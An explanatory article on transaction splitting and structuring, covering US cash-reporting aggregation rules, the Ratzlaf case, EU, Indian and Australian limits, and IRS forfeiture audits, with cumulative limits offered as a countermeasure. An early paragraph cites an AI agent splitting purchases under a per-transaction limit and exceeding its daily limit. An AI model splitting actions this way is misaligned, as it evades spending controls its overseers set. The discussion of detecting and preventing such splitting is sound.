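# Splitting Transactions to Stay Below Thresholds, and Cumulative Limits as a Countermeasure

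## Why a limit on single transactions invites splitting

Splitting means dividing one transaction, or one need, into several smaller transactions so that none crosses a threshold. A threshold is an amount above which somebody must approve, report or refuse a transaction. People split cash deposits to keep banks from reporting them, and they split purchases and invoices to avoid a superior's review. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as payment or ordering software. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), an agent makes three purchases of $90, each within a $100 limit, and ends the day $20 over a daily limit of $250.

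### Why thresholds exist

Reviewing a small transaction can cost more than it saves. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Purchase guidelines* allow an official to make a "micro-purchase" without inviting competing quotations if the price seems reasonable, and note that verifying a price may cost more than an agency would save by catching overcharges. The ceiling for such purchases rose to $15,000 in October 2025, according to *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025) from GSA SmartPay, the government's payment-card programme. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Contracting Cone* lists less paperwork and a shorter wait among the advantages of micro-purchases, and lists among the drawbacks that buyers may not split a requirement to stay under the threshold.

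Checking only payments above a threshold can save a company a lot of work. Suppose it makes 1,000 payments a month, 40 of them above $10,000, and a manager needs fifteen minutes to check each one. Checking every payment takes 250 hours, more than one person works in a month. Checking only the 40 large ones takes ten hours, and if they carry most of the money, the company keeps most of the protection with a twenty-fifth of the work. This is a good compromise as long as nobody can choose whether a payment falls above or below the threshold.

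### Approval, reporting and prohibition

Transactions above some thresholds must wait for approval from a person with authority. A company might, for example, require a manager to approve payments above $10,000. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an AI purchasing agent has the same threshold, and its $45,000 order waits until a manager approves it.

Other limits allow the transaction but trigger a report to an authority. US financial institutions file a currency transaction report (CTR) on cash totalling more than $10,000 in one business day. That threshold still applies, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department might raise it and might consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

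A bank files a CTR based on the amount alone, but a suspicious activity report (SAR) also requires a judgement. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects both reports, and the bank regulators explained the test in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). An institution must file a SAR on transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, among other things, that the customer designed them to evade a report.

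A third kind of threshold prohibits transactions above it. From 10 July 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) bars traders in goods and services from making or accepting cash payments of more than €10,000. Until now, EU law has only required traders who handle cash payments of €10,000 or more to carry out anti-money-laundering duties, and the legislators concluded that those duties had not reduced the risk enough. The ban does not cover payments between private individuals or cash that customers deposit at a bank, but the bank must report deposits above the limit to the national financial intelligence unit, which analyses such reports.

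How much a successful split harms the organisation or state that set the threshold depends on the kind of threshold. If a customer avoids a report, investigators lose a record, but the transaction would have been lawful at full size, and the bank may still notice the pattern a month later and file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If an employee avoids an approval, the money has usually gone by the time anyone adds up the invoices.

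### Five payments of $9,600

The company with the $10,000 approval rule has a per-transaction limit. Its accounts staff, or their software, compare each payment with $10,000 and ignore earlier ones. A $48,000 payment to a supplier therefore goes to the manager, but the same amount split into five payments of $9,600 does not.

The general count is simple. Let *T* be the total and *L* the largest single payment that passes without review. The smallest number of pieces is *T* divided by *L*, rounded up:

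*n* = ⌈*T* / *L*⌉

For the company, 48,000 / 10,000 is 4.8, so *n* is 5. Five payments could total up to $50,000, which leaves $2,000 of slack. The splitter can use this slack to make the payments equal, or to vary them so that they look less alike. The splitter can also make more than five payments. Ten payments of $4,800 would each be well below the limit, but would require five more invoices.

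The wording of a threshold can change how many payments a total must be split into. A rule that applies "above $10,000" lets a payment of exactly $10,000 through, so $50,000 can be split into five payments. If the rule applies to "$10,000 or more", the largest payment it lets through is $9,999.99, and splitting $50,000 takes six.

Each extra piece may incur a bank fee, takes time to prepare and enter as another invoice, and carries a risk that somebody notices. If the fees and time come to *c* for each extra piece, and escaping review is worth *B* to the splitter, then, leaving the risk aside, splitting a transaction into *n* pieces is worthwhile whenever (*n* − 1) × *c* is less than *B*. Carrying cash to five bank branches takes an afternoon, entering five invoices in accounting software takes a few minutes, and using a program that issues payments automatically takes even less time. When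 *c* is close to zero, the risk of being noticed is the only real deterrent.

That risk grows with the number of pieces. If each piece has an independent chance *p* of attracting attention, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 percent, five pieces give a chance of about 10 percent. If the company lowered its threshold to $1,000, the same $48,000 would take 48 pieces and the chance would rise to about 62 percent, but the manager would also have to approve every honest payment between $1,000 and $10,000. The formula's assumption of independence may not hold, because the same clerk may handle all the pieces. The risk is higher than the formula gives if an attentive clerk sees five near-identical invoices, and zero if the clerk never checks them.

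### The dimensions along which a total can divide

Every split divides the amount. Spreading the pieces across different people, accounts, purposes or periods keeps them apart in the records, so that nobody adds them together. To add them up, an organisation needs an aggregation rule, which sets out which transactions count towards one total: those of one person, account, purpose or period. It also has to decide whose total it is counting. This is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the transactions take place.

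| Dimension | The $48,000 after division | Information the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Five invoices of $9,600 from one supplier on one day | The day's earlier payments as well as the current one |
| Time | One invoice of $9,600 in each of five weeks | Payment records that go back at least five weeks |
| Account | Payments from several accounts or departmental budgets | A list of the accounts that belong to one principal |
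| Person | Five employees, each with one invoice | The principal, and the need, for which each employee acted |
| Institution | Payments through several banks | Records from the other banks, or one ledger that covers them all |
| Supplier | Invoices from several firms under common control | The owners, addresses and bank details of suppliers |
| Description | Separate invoices for "equipment", "installation" and "training" | The contract or project to which each invoice belongs |

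Splitters can combine these methods. If the five invoices come from two related suppliers over five weeks, a check of one supplier covers only two or three payments, and a check of one week covers only a single payment of $9,600. To see the $48,000 total, the organisation has to add up the payments to both suppliers across all five weeks.

Some laws apply one limit in several ways at once. India's Income-tax Act 2025 took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the Central Board of Direct Taxes' *Income-tax Act, 2025 comes into force from 1st April, 2026* (2026). Section 186, reproduced in *Mode of undertaking transactions* by ICAI, the country's accountancy institute, forbids anyone to receive ₹200,000 or more except by traceable means such as an account-payee cheque or an electronic transfer. The limit applies to the total from one person in a day, to a single transaction, and to all transactions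 with one person that relate to one event or occasion. A caterer who takes ₹150,000 in cash from one client for a wedding's food on Monday and another ₹150,000 in cash for its service on Thursday stays below the daily limit but still breaks the rule, because both payments relate to the same wedding.

The European Union's cash limit is worded more broadly and applies to a single operation or to several "which appear to be linked". The regulation defines linked transactions as those with a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period, but does not set the length of that period. The US definition of structuring, the legal term for arranging cash transactions to evade a reporting rule, is broader still. As given in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, it covers people acting alone or together, with any amount, at one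 or more institutions and on one or more days.

A definition of splitting can cover transactions spread across several banks, even though no single bank has records of them all. The examiners' manual therefore lists signs of splitting that a bank can look for, such as money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, in groups that total less than $10,000. Even this kind of inference is hard when the records carry no names. EU legislators noted that anonymity in crypto-assets makes linked transactions difficult to identify, and they prohibited crypto-asset companies from keeping anonymous accounts.

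### Evasion and innocent repetition

A shop that deposits $8,000 of takings every day puts $40,000 in the bank over a five-day week, and the bank never files a CTR. Someone who already has $40,000 in cash and deposits $8,000 a day leaves the same five entries in the bank's records. The shop is depositing each day's takings as they come in, while the other depositor is splitting a larger sum. To tell them apart, the bank has to look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer's business.

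Amounts just under the threshold do not prove structuring either. A customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday looks more suspicious than the shop, yet FFIEC tells examiners not to assume that structuring has occurred. The bank should look further into the transactions and the customer before it decides. But FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling in reply to an institution's enquiry, does list a series of deposits of, for example, $9,900 on different days as the first basic form of structuring. These deposits need no CTR, because the bank adds up cash within one business day only, but they are still structuring if the customer chose the amounts to avoid the report.

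Some cases are hard to classify. A shopkeeper who takes in $12,000 on a Saturday and deposits $9,000 on Monday may be keeping $3,000 as change for the till, or may be avoiding a form, and the deposit slip is the same either way. Invoices raise the same difficulty. Five monthly bills of $9,600 for cleaning are ordinary if the company orders the work month by month, but they are a split if someone had already decided to spend $48,000 and arranged monthly bills to avoid the manager's review.

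Treating all repeated transactions as evasion would be expensive, mostly for honest businesses and their banks. In their 2025 guidance, FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that transactions at or near $10,000 do not, on their own, oblige an institution to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a law firm's note, reports that Treasury Under Secretary Hurley called the time and money institutions spend on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. But if repeated transactions were never treated as evasion, anyone who wanted to avoid the $10,000 rule could do so by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones.

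### Four responses

Legislators can punish splitting that is meant to evade a threshold. The US Congress did this for cash in 1986 in response to drug traffickers' use of structured transactions, according to the Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Auditors and banks can look for patterns such as bunching, where more transactions fall just below a threshold than a smooth distribution would predict. An organisation can set a cumulative limit, which applies to the running total of transactions, so that a second $9,600 payment to a supplier brings the total to $19,200 and goes to the manager. Reviewers can also pick transactions of every size at random, so that no amount is certain to escape review.

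A velocity limit caps the total amount or number of transactions within a stated period, called a window. Someone who can wait may avoid the limit by spreading the pieces of a split transaction over several windows. The equivalent for an AI agent is a cumulative budget, where software outside the model keeps a running total of the agent's actions and checks it before each new one.

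## Cash structuring: the reporting rule, the daily total and the offence

US banks add up the cash each customer pays in or takes out during a day and report totals above $10,000. A separate law makes it a crime to arrange cash transactions to avoid the report.

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were making more use of banks, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The Act let the Secretary of the Treasury decide which cash transactions had to be reported, and in 1972 the Secretary chose those over $10,000. That threshold has not changed, although consumer prices have risen more than sevenfold, so the rule now covers sums worth much less in real terms. The Secretary could also have required customers to report, but required it only of financial institutions. When a customer deposits $12,000 in cash, the bank checks the customer's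 identity and files a currency transaction report (CTR), and the deposit goes ahead.

In testimony to Congress, the Department of Justice (2018) described crime as a business in which people must constantly hide, move and access their money. A currency transaction report (CTR) gives investigators a name, a date and an amount for cash entering or leaving a bank.

Treasury can also order institutions in a particular area to report smaller amounts. Some money services businesses (such as cheque cashers and money transmitters) in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). The national threshold, however, may rise. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed increases that would apply to suspicious activity reports (SARs) as well as CTRs, PYMNTS reported.

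### How a bank adds up the day's cash

The aggregation rule for CTRs is section 1010.313 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Aggregation*, text in force in August 2026). Banks and other financial institutions, except casinos, must treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day.

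A bank must add together the cash a customer deposits at all its domestic branches on the same day. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch and $5,000 at another, the total is $11,000 and the bank must file a CTR. Cash deposited at a different bank does not count toward this total.

Banks keep separate totals for cash in and cash out. A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays below $10,000 on both totals. Banks do not subtract withdrawals from deposits, so a customer who deposits $12,000 and withdraws $12,000 has gone over the threshold twice.

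Deposits made at night, at a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day's total. If a shopkeeper puts $6,000 in the bank's night safe on Saturday and deposits $5,000 at the counter on Monday, Monday's total is $11,000.

The daily total is counted per person, even if that person uses several accounts or sends somebody else to the bank. Treasury gave examples when it issued the rule, and NASD relayed them to securities brokers in *Treasury Department Adopts Changes to the Requirements Concerning Financial Recordkeeping* (1987). A report is required when two people together pay more than $10,000 into one account, or when one person spreads more than $10,000 over several accounts.

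All of this depends on what the bank knows. In FinCEN's *When a customer has established bank accounts for each of several establishments* (1989), a ruling on a company with two restaurants and a wholesale business, the company's staff deposit $30,000 in one account and $9,000 in another on the same day. If an employee or a computer system at the bank connects the two, the bank files one CTR for $39,000. If three different people made the deposits at different times and the bank has no system that adds up accounts, it files a CTR for $30,000 and the $9,000 goes unreported. (A further $35,000 did not count, under exemption rules that are now out of date.)

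Under this condition, a bank benefits from knowing little. Treasury addressed the worst form of this problem in 1987 by counting "willful blindness" as knowledge. If a bank's staff suspect structuring and deliberately ask no questions, the law treats the bank as if it knew. A bank must also use any system it already has that can connect transactions. Treasury did not require banks to buy such systems, and only urged them to consider this ability when they next bought software.

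### Why Treasury wrote the rule in 1987

Before 1987, the duty to add up a day's transactions appeared only as an instruction on the CTR form, which was a weak basis for a prosecution. Federal prosecutors used general laws against concealing facts from the government, or causing someone else to commit an offence, to charge people who split cash. The courts disagreed about whether those laws applied.

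In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), an appeals court accepted the prosecutors' theory against a man accused of turning about $185,200 in cash into roughly 21 cashier's cheques (cheques a bank draws on its own funds), each for less than $10,000 and some in false names. Other appeals courts rejected similar prosecutions, most prominently in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985). When Treasury proposed the new rule in August 1986, it cited *Anzalone* as a sign that its regulations might not support prosecutions over structured transactions. NASD's *Proposed Changes to the Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting of Currency* (1986) reprints the proposal.

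In response, Congress made structuring an offence for customers, and Treasury moved the instruction for banks from the form into the regulations. Most commenters on the proposal objected to the aggregation rule, largely because they did not know what being "aware" of a customer's other transactions meant or whether they would have to buy new computers. Treasury changed "is aware" to "has knowledge" and explained the term. The final rule took effect in May 1987. According to the article *Money Laundering* (1990), it treats transactions as one only if they involve one person and total more than $10,000 in a day, and the bank knows both facts.

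The Justice Department was worried about "smurfing", in which an organisation sends many people to many banks with less than $10,000 each. Treasury had also proposed that anyone who bought cashier's cheques, money orders or similar instruments with more than $3,000 in cash should have to sign a statement saying whether their purchases that day, at any institution, came to more than $10,000. Lying would have been a crime. The plan drew some of the heaviest opposition, and Treasury left it out of the final rule. In 1988, Congress took the narrower step of requiring institutions to identify people who buy such instruments with $3,000 or more in cash.

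### What counts as structuring

A customer can get around the daily total by waiting until the next day or going to another bank, but the criminal offence covers both. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans three acts when done to evade the reporting rules: causing a bank to fail to file a required report, causing it to file one with a material omission or misstatement, and structuring a transaction. Attempting to structure a transaction, or helping someone else do it, is also an offence.

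The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to ten, with a higher fine, if the offender is also breaking another US law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

Treasury's regulations define "structure", which the statute leaves undefined. The definition covers any amount and any number of people, institutions or days, as long as the purpose is to evade a CTR. It includes both breaking up a sum above $10,000 and carrying out a series of transactions that are each $10,000 or less. FinCEN and the bank regulators restated the definition in their joint guidance of 9 October 2025, adding that the cash need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

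The following examples show that the reporting duty and the offence do not always arise together. The third column assumes that the bank knows about the customer's transactions with it.

| Cash the customer deposits | Largest daily total at one bank | CTR required? | Offence if the purpose is to avoid a CTR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches of one bank on one day | $11,000 | Yes | Yes |
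| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday at one bank | $9,000 | No | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of two banks on one day | $9,000 | No | Yes |
| $2,000 in four deposits of $500 | $2,000 or less | No | No, because the full $2,000 would not require a CTR |

The examples with $18,000 and $2,000 come from a Senate committee's report on the 1986 law, which the justices quoted in *Ratzlaf*. In the committee's version, somebody uses $18,000 in cash to buy two cashier's cheques for $9,000 each, at two banks or on two days. The purchases are an offence if the buyer specifically intends to keep the banks from filing CTRs, but lawful if the buyer has any other reason, such as owing $9,000 to each of two people.

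The Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act Manual* (1997) includes a ruling on a customer who bought cashier's cheques with cash and never spent more than $10,000 on them in one business day. The bank did not have to file a CTR, but the purchases might still be structuring. If the customer had spent more than $10,000 in a day, the bank would have had to file, even if each cheque was for less.

Section 5324 also covers the evasion of Treasury's special orders, so where an order lowers the reporting threshold, splitting smaller sums can be criminal. Splitting $2,000 into four parts evades no reporting requirement at an ordinary bank, but it could be an offence at a Texas money services business that has to report from $1,000.

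### Ratzlaf v. United States

A person commits the offence only if they intend to avoid the report. The question in *Ratzlaf* was whether they must also know that avoiding it is illegal.

Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino on 20 October 1988, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and said he did not want a written report. The staff told him they had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque for the full debt without reporting it. They then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

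The banks had to report cash above $10,000 as well, so Ratzlaf went from one to another buying cashier's cheques for $9,500 each, and paid off $76,000 of the debt with them. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled the purchases when the banks said they would have to file a report. The aggregation rule stopped the purchases at those banks, but the couple simply went to others.

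The judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and had tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was a crime. The jury convicted him and the appeals court upheld the conviction, but in January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four.

Section 5324 of the law prohibited structuring to evade a report, and section 5322 set the punishment for "willfully violating" that prohibition. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the word "willfully" would add nothing if the purpose of evasion were enough to convict. In cases about other parts of the same law, appeals courts had also read the word as requiring a purpose to disobey the law. The Court therefore held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

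The government argued that nobody structures cash innocently, so anyone who does it must know it is wrong. Ginsburg disagreed, and gave the example of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks CTRs make a tax audit more likely. The government conceded that she could be prosecuted under its reading. Other people might structure cash because they fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

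Ginsburg also pointed out that people often split transactions lawfully. An 1862 law imposed a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, and the Court said in 1873 that a person could avoid it by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques. In 1994, taxpayers could make a tax-free gift of $10,000 on 31 December and another the next day.

Customers also had little chance to learn about the offence at the bank. Treasury had considered requiring banks to tell their cash customers about it, but withdrew the proposal in 1989, so a teller could mention the $10,000 report without saying that avoiding it was a crime.

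Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the general rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. In his view, "willfully" meant that a person knew about the report and set out to evade it. Nearly all the appeals courts that had considered the question had taken the same view. Anyone who met that test already knew that the government regulated large cash transactions, so had little basis for claiming a lack of warning. He also rejected the comparison with taxes. Tax law is full of thresholds, and Congress expects people to plan around them, but a person who evades a CTR deprives the government of all the information the report is meant to collect.

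Blackmun's answer about the business owner is weaker. He doubted that the law would apply to her if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits. But in Ginsburg's example her reason was to avoid the reports, and the statute prohibits structuring deposits for that purpose.

The dissenters also predicted that prosecution would become difficult or impossible in most cases. The majority replied that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct. The dissenters were right in the short term. According to *Structuring*, a page in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, many pending cases collapsed because agents had not looked for evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. People with earlier convictions began asking the courts to overturn them. Congress changed the law within nine months, before anyone could find out how well investigators would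 adapt.

On 23 September 1994, section 5324 gained its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report, which in practice means proving that the defendant knew about it. Ginsburg's business owner would now be committing a crime. So would somebody who makes small deposits for fear that burglars might learn of a CTR, because that person is still trying to avoid the report. Making small deposits for fear of being robbed on the way to the bank is not an offence.

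The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Sperrazza* (2016), a comment on a later case, notes that "structure" has proved hard to define exactly. The Supreme Court described it as breaking up a single transaction above the threshold. That fits Ratzlaf, who had a bag of cash and one debt to pay, but it fits the business owner less well. Her takings arrive a little at a time, so somebody has to decide whether a week's takings are one sum. Treasury's definition avoids this problem because it covers any series of smaller transactions, but whether a series counts as structuring then depends almost entirely on the person's purpose.

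### Suspicious activity reports after October 2025

A computer can calculate the total that triggers a currency transaction report (CTR), but not a customer's purpose. Banks must therefore also file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a customer of keeping transactions below the threshold to evade the reporting rule. Transactions over several days can count together toward the $5,000 minimum for a SAR, so a bank can report a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday.

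The regulations do not specify how many days a bank must look back for structuring. An institution asked FinCEN about this in 2005, and the 2025 guidance cites the reply to support matching monitoring to the institution's risk, given its products, customers and locations. A small-town bank that serves a few familiar shops can do less monitoring than a bank near a border that serves many cash businesses. A bank normally has 30 days after detecting the suspicious facts to file a suspicious activity report, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

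The October 2025 guidance did not change these rules, but it clarified that they require less than banks had been doing. It confirmed that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. After filing a SAR, a bank does not have to conduct a separate review of the customer to see whether the activity has continued, although many banks had come to treat this as an obligation. A bank also does not have to record why it decided against filing, and if it chooses to, a short statement will usually do.

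Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers often deposit slightly less than $10,000, and 50 of them do it to avoid CTRs. If the bank reports them all, investigators receive 950 reports about innocent people along with the 50 they want. If the bank's staff first look at each customer's business and past deposits, they might report 100 customers, including 40 of the 50. Investigators then have a tenth as many reports to read, and four in ten are useful, but ten people who are structuring go unreported.

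Whether that exchange is a good one depends on how carefully the staff look. SARs take time to prepare, and the guidance makes it easier to decide against filing one. If the bank keeps no record of the decision, an examiner a year later may be unable to tell whether staff found an innocent explanation for the deposits or never considered them. The main protection is that the duty also covers a bank with "reason to suspect" evasion, so a bank that had clear signs of structuring cannot escape the duty by saying that it suspected nothing.

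Even careful staff can judge only what they see at their own bank. A bank that sold Ratzlaf a single $9,500 cheque had very little evidence of structuring. The banks where he and his wife cancelled their purchases after hearing about the report had much stronger evidence. The SAR duty now covers attempted as well as completed transactions, so a bank in the same position would have to consider filing.

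### Linked payments in Europe and single transactions in Australia

The US daily total has a precise cutoff, so banks can apply it automatically, but customers can also plan around it. The European Union has chosen a less precise test for its coming €10,000 limit on cash payments to traders. Linked payments will be counted together even if they fall on different days.

If a buyer offers a car dealer €6,000 in cash on Monday and another €6,000 on Thursday for the same car, the dealer will have to refuse the second payment, whether or not the buyer meant to evade the limit. This avoids the question that divided the court in *Ratzlaf*, but it leaves traders to judge which payments are linked.

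US law already uses a similar test outside banking. Under FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*, ordinary businesses must report cash of more than $10,000 received in one transaction or in two or more related ones. An American dealer could therefore accept $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Thursday for one car, but would have to report the $12,000. Section 5324 also prohibits customers from structuring their payments to avoid this report.

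Australia relies more heavily on the offence. Under its Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, banks and other regulated businesses file a threshold transaction report when a customer pays or receives A$10,000 or more in physical cash. The threshold applies to a single transaction, with no weekly or monthly total. Section 142 of the Act makes it an offence to split cash transactions to avoid the report, and lets a court infer the purpose from circumstances such as the transactions' amounts, timing and locations. If these make it reasonable to conclude that avoiding a report was the sole or dominant purpose, the defendant has to prove that it was not.

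## What enforcement against structuring has caught and what it has cost

From 2012 to 2014, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, seized tens of millions of dollars from people and businesses they suspected of structuring. Auditors later found no sign of any other crime in most of these cases, and both the IRS and Congress restricted such seizures. The reporting rule also takes up banks' time. They file more than 16 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) a year, and investigators open only a small share of them.

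The investigators mostly used civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property instead of its owner and can keep it without convicting anyone. Agents first need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the money was involved in structuring. If the owner contests the seizure, the government must show that the money was more likely than not involved in structuring. It made no difference to these seizures whether the owner had earned the money lawfully.

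### The 2017 audit

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. Its 2017 report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, examined a random sample of the investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which agents had seized assets by civil process, mainly for structuring.

| Investigations | Number |
|---|---|
| All that fitted the description | 431 |
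| Random sample | 306 |
| Left after the auditors dropped five that did not fit | 301 |
| Auditors could determine where the money came from | 278 |
| No evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity | 252 |
| No evidence of a tax violation either | 231 |

The 252 investigations are 91 percent of the 278. The sample covered about 70 percent of all the investigations, so sampling error could have changed this figure very little. The 23 investigations that the auditors could not classify are a larger source of uncertainty, because some of the files were sealed or contained secret grand jury material, and these may have been the more serious cases. But even if all 23 involved other crimes, the share without any would still be 84 percent.

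But the auditors could report only what was in the files, and agents had often not looked for other crimes. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which agents identified a pattern of deposits, took the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on. Some owners may have been hiding income that nobody investigated. The sample also excludes structuring cases that agents pursued only through criminal forfeiture or without seizing anything, so the 91 percent figure does not describe everyone who structures cash.

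In the 231 investigations that found no evidence of tax violations or other crimes, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each. Most of the 252 cases with lawful money involved cash-heavy businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Another 26 investigations found crimes such as bank fraud, illegal gambling and drug dealing, and 21 found tax violations. Together these make up 17 percent of the 278 investigations.

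### Seizing first and asking later

Agents relied mainly on patterns in bank records. TIGTA obtained warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. The documents listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89 percent of these investigations, and transactions on consecutive days in 86 percent. A shop that deposits its cash every evening can produce both patterns. The documents for only six investigations showed that agents had interviewed the owner before the seizure.

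Some of the records also contained evidence against structuring. In 29 percent of the documents, the owner had made some cash transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would not do. In 37 percent, the bank had added up several transactions on the same day and filed a CTR, usually without the customer's knowledge. Daily aggregation had worked in those cases, and the government already had at least some of the reports it accused the owner of trying to prevent.

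The IRS explained that agents often seized money before interviewing the owner so that the owner could not move it. The auditors accepted that this was sometimes necessary, but pointed out that judges had to approve warrants without hearing what the owner knew or intended. The judges therefore had no direct evidence of the knowledge and intent that distinguish criminal structuring from a habit of making small deposits.

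The auditors read records of 229 interviews, 210 of them held after the seizure. In 141 interviews, the owner knew that cash transactions above $10,000 led to some kind of form and admitted deliberately keeping transactions below that amount. Most of the owners had therefore probably broken the law. In another 59, the owner did not know about any form and so could not have committed the offence, but most of these owners had already lost access to their money by the time they were interviewed.

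### The reasons owners gave

In 54 interviews, the owners gave explanations that agents could have checked. Some said they were depositing ordinary business takings or withdrawing cash to buy stock, and others had insurance policies that required transactions under $10,000. IRS procedures told agents to consider every realistic defence before forfeiting property, but in 43 of these cases the auditors found no evidence that the agents had done so.

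Another 30 owners said that a friend or someone at the bank had advised them to stay below $10,000, or that they wanted to avoid bank fees, the trouble of filling out forms, or the danger of carrying more cash. TIGTA called all of these explanations reasonable, but keeping a deposit small to avoid the reporting form is structuring even if the motive is only convenience.

In 39 interviews, the owners acknowledged wanting to keep their transactions from the government. One "wanted to avoid an audit", as did the business owner in Justice Ginsburg's example in *Ratzlaf*. Yet the IRS rarely audited these owners. Agents referred 12 of the 39 cases to the division that examines small businesses, and only five of the 301 seizure cases showed any evidence of a civil income tax examination. An audit might have recovered unpaid tax from the owners who owed it without taking money from the others.

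How much an owner lost depended heavily on the settlement. A car dealership that denied structuring about $359,000 lost all of the roughly $262,000 agents had seized. In a case from the same field office, agents had evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid an IRS audit, but they returned $450,000 of the $500,000 they seized.

Courts had little chance to correct such differences. Only one owner in the sample pursued a case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 investigations, the government appeared to have agreed not to prosecute as part of a settlement. Giving up part of the money can be safer for an owner who faces legal fees and a possible felony charge, even one with a good defence.

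Police forces and other agencies that took part in an investigation could ask for up to 80 percent of any money forfeited. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $25.3 million went to state, local and other federal agencies.

### The limits of 2014 and 2019

In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless exceptional circumstances justified it and a senior official approved. The *New York Times* reported on the seizures that month. The Department of Justice announced a similar policy in March 2015.

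The number of structuring investigations in which agents used civil forfeiture was already declining, from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it dropped to 22 in 2015. The auditors reviewed 28 investigations from 2015, including some with criminal forfeitures, and judged that the government had violated the new policy in five of them. In three others they found no evidence that it had followed the policy, though the IRS disagreed.

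The auditors recommended returning the money in cases with no other illegal activity. The IRS agreed to review past forfeitures, sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to apply, and had received 454 petitions by the time it responded. But it did not agree to simply return the $17.1 million, because the law had never required the money to come from an illegal source.

Since the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the IRS may use civil forfeiture to seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to find the owners and notify them within 30 days, unless a court allows longer. An owner then has 30 days to request a hearing. If one does, the IRS must return the property unless the court finds, normally within another 30 days, probable cause to believe both that structuring took place and that the money came from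 crime or helped to conceal one.

The Act is firmer than the 2014 policy, which the IRS could have withdrawn and which never defined "exceptional circumstances". But it restricts only civil forfeiture by the IRS. Other agencies can still seize lawfully earned money under the older rules, and prosecutors can still charge its owner with structuring.

### How much investigators use the reports

The structuring offence exists to make sure CTRs are filed, so its value depends partly on how useful the reports are. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Over the same period, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them, or nine million, through FinCEN's online portal.

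Portal records do not capture all use of the reports. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could download the reports to their own systems, and FinCEN does not track what they do with these copies. GAO therefore also collected access data from several agencies' systems. Across the portal and those systems, agencies opened less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

GAO also calculated that the $10,000 threshold of 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if Treasury had adjusted it for inflation. That adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused reports, possibly by raising the threshold.

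CTRs can still be useful even though few are ever used, because a bank cannot tell in advance which customers will become suspects. A shop records months of security footage for the same reason, though it may watch only the hour in which a burglary took place. But the shop's camera costs almost nothing to run, whereas someone has to take the time to check and file each CTR.

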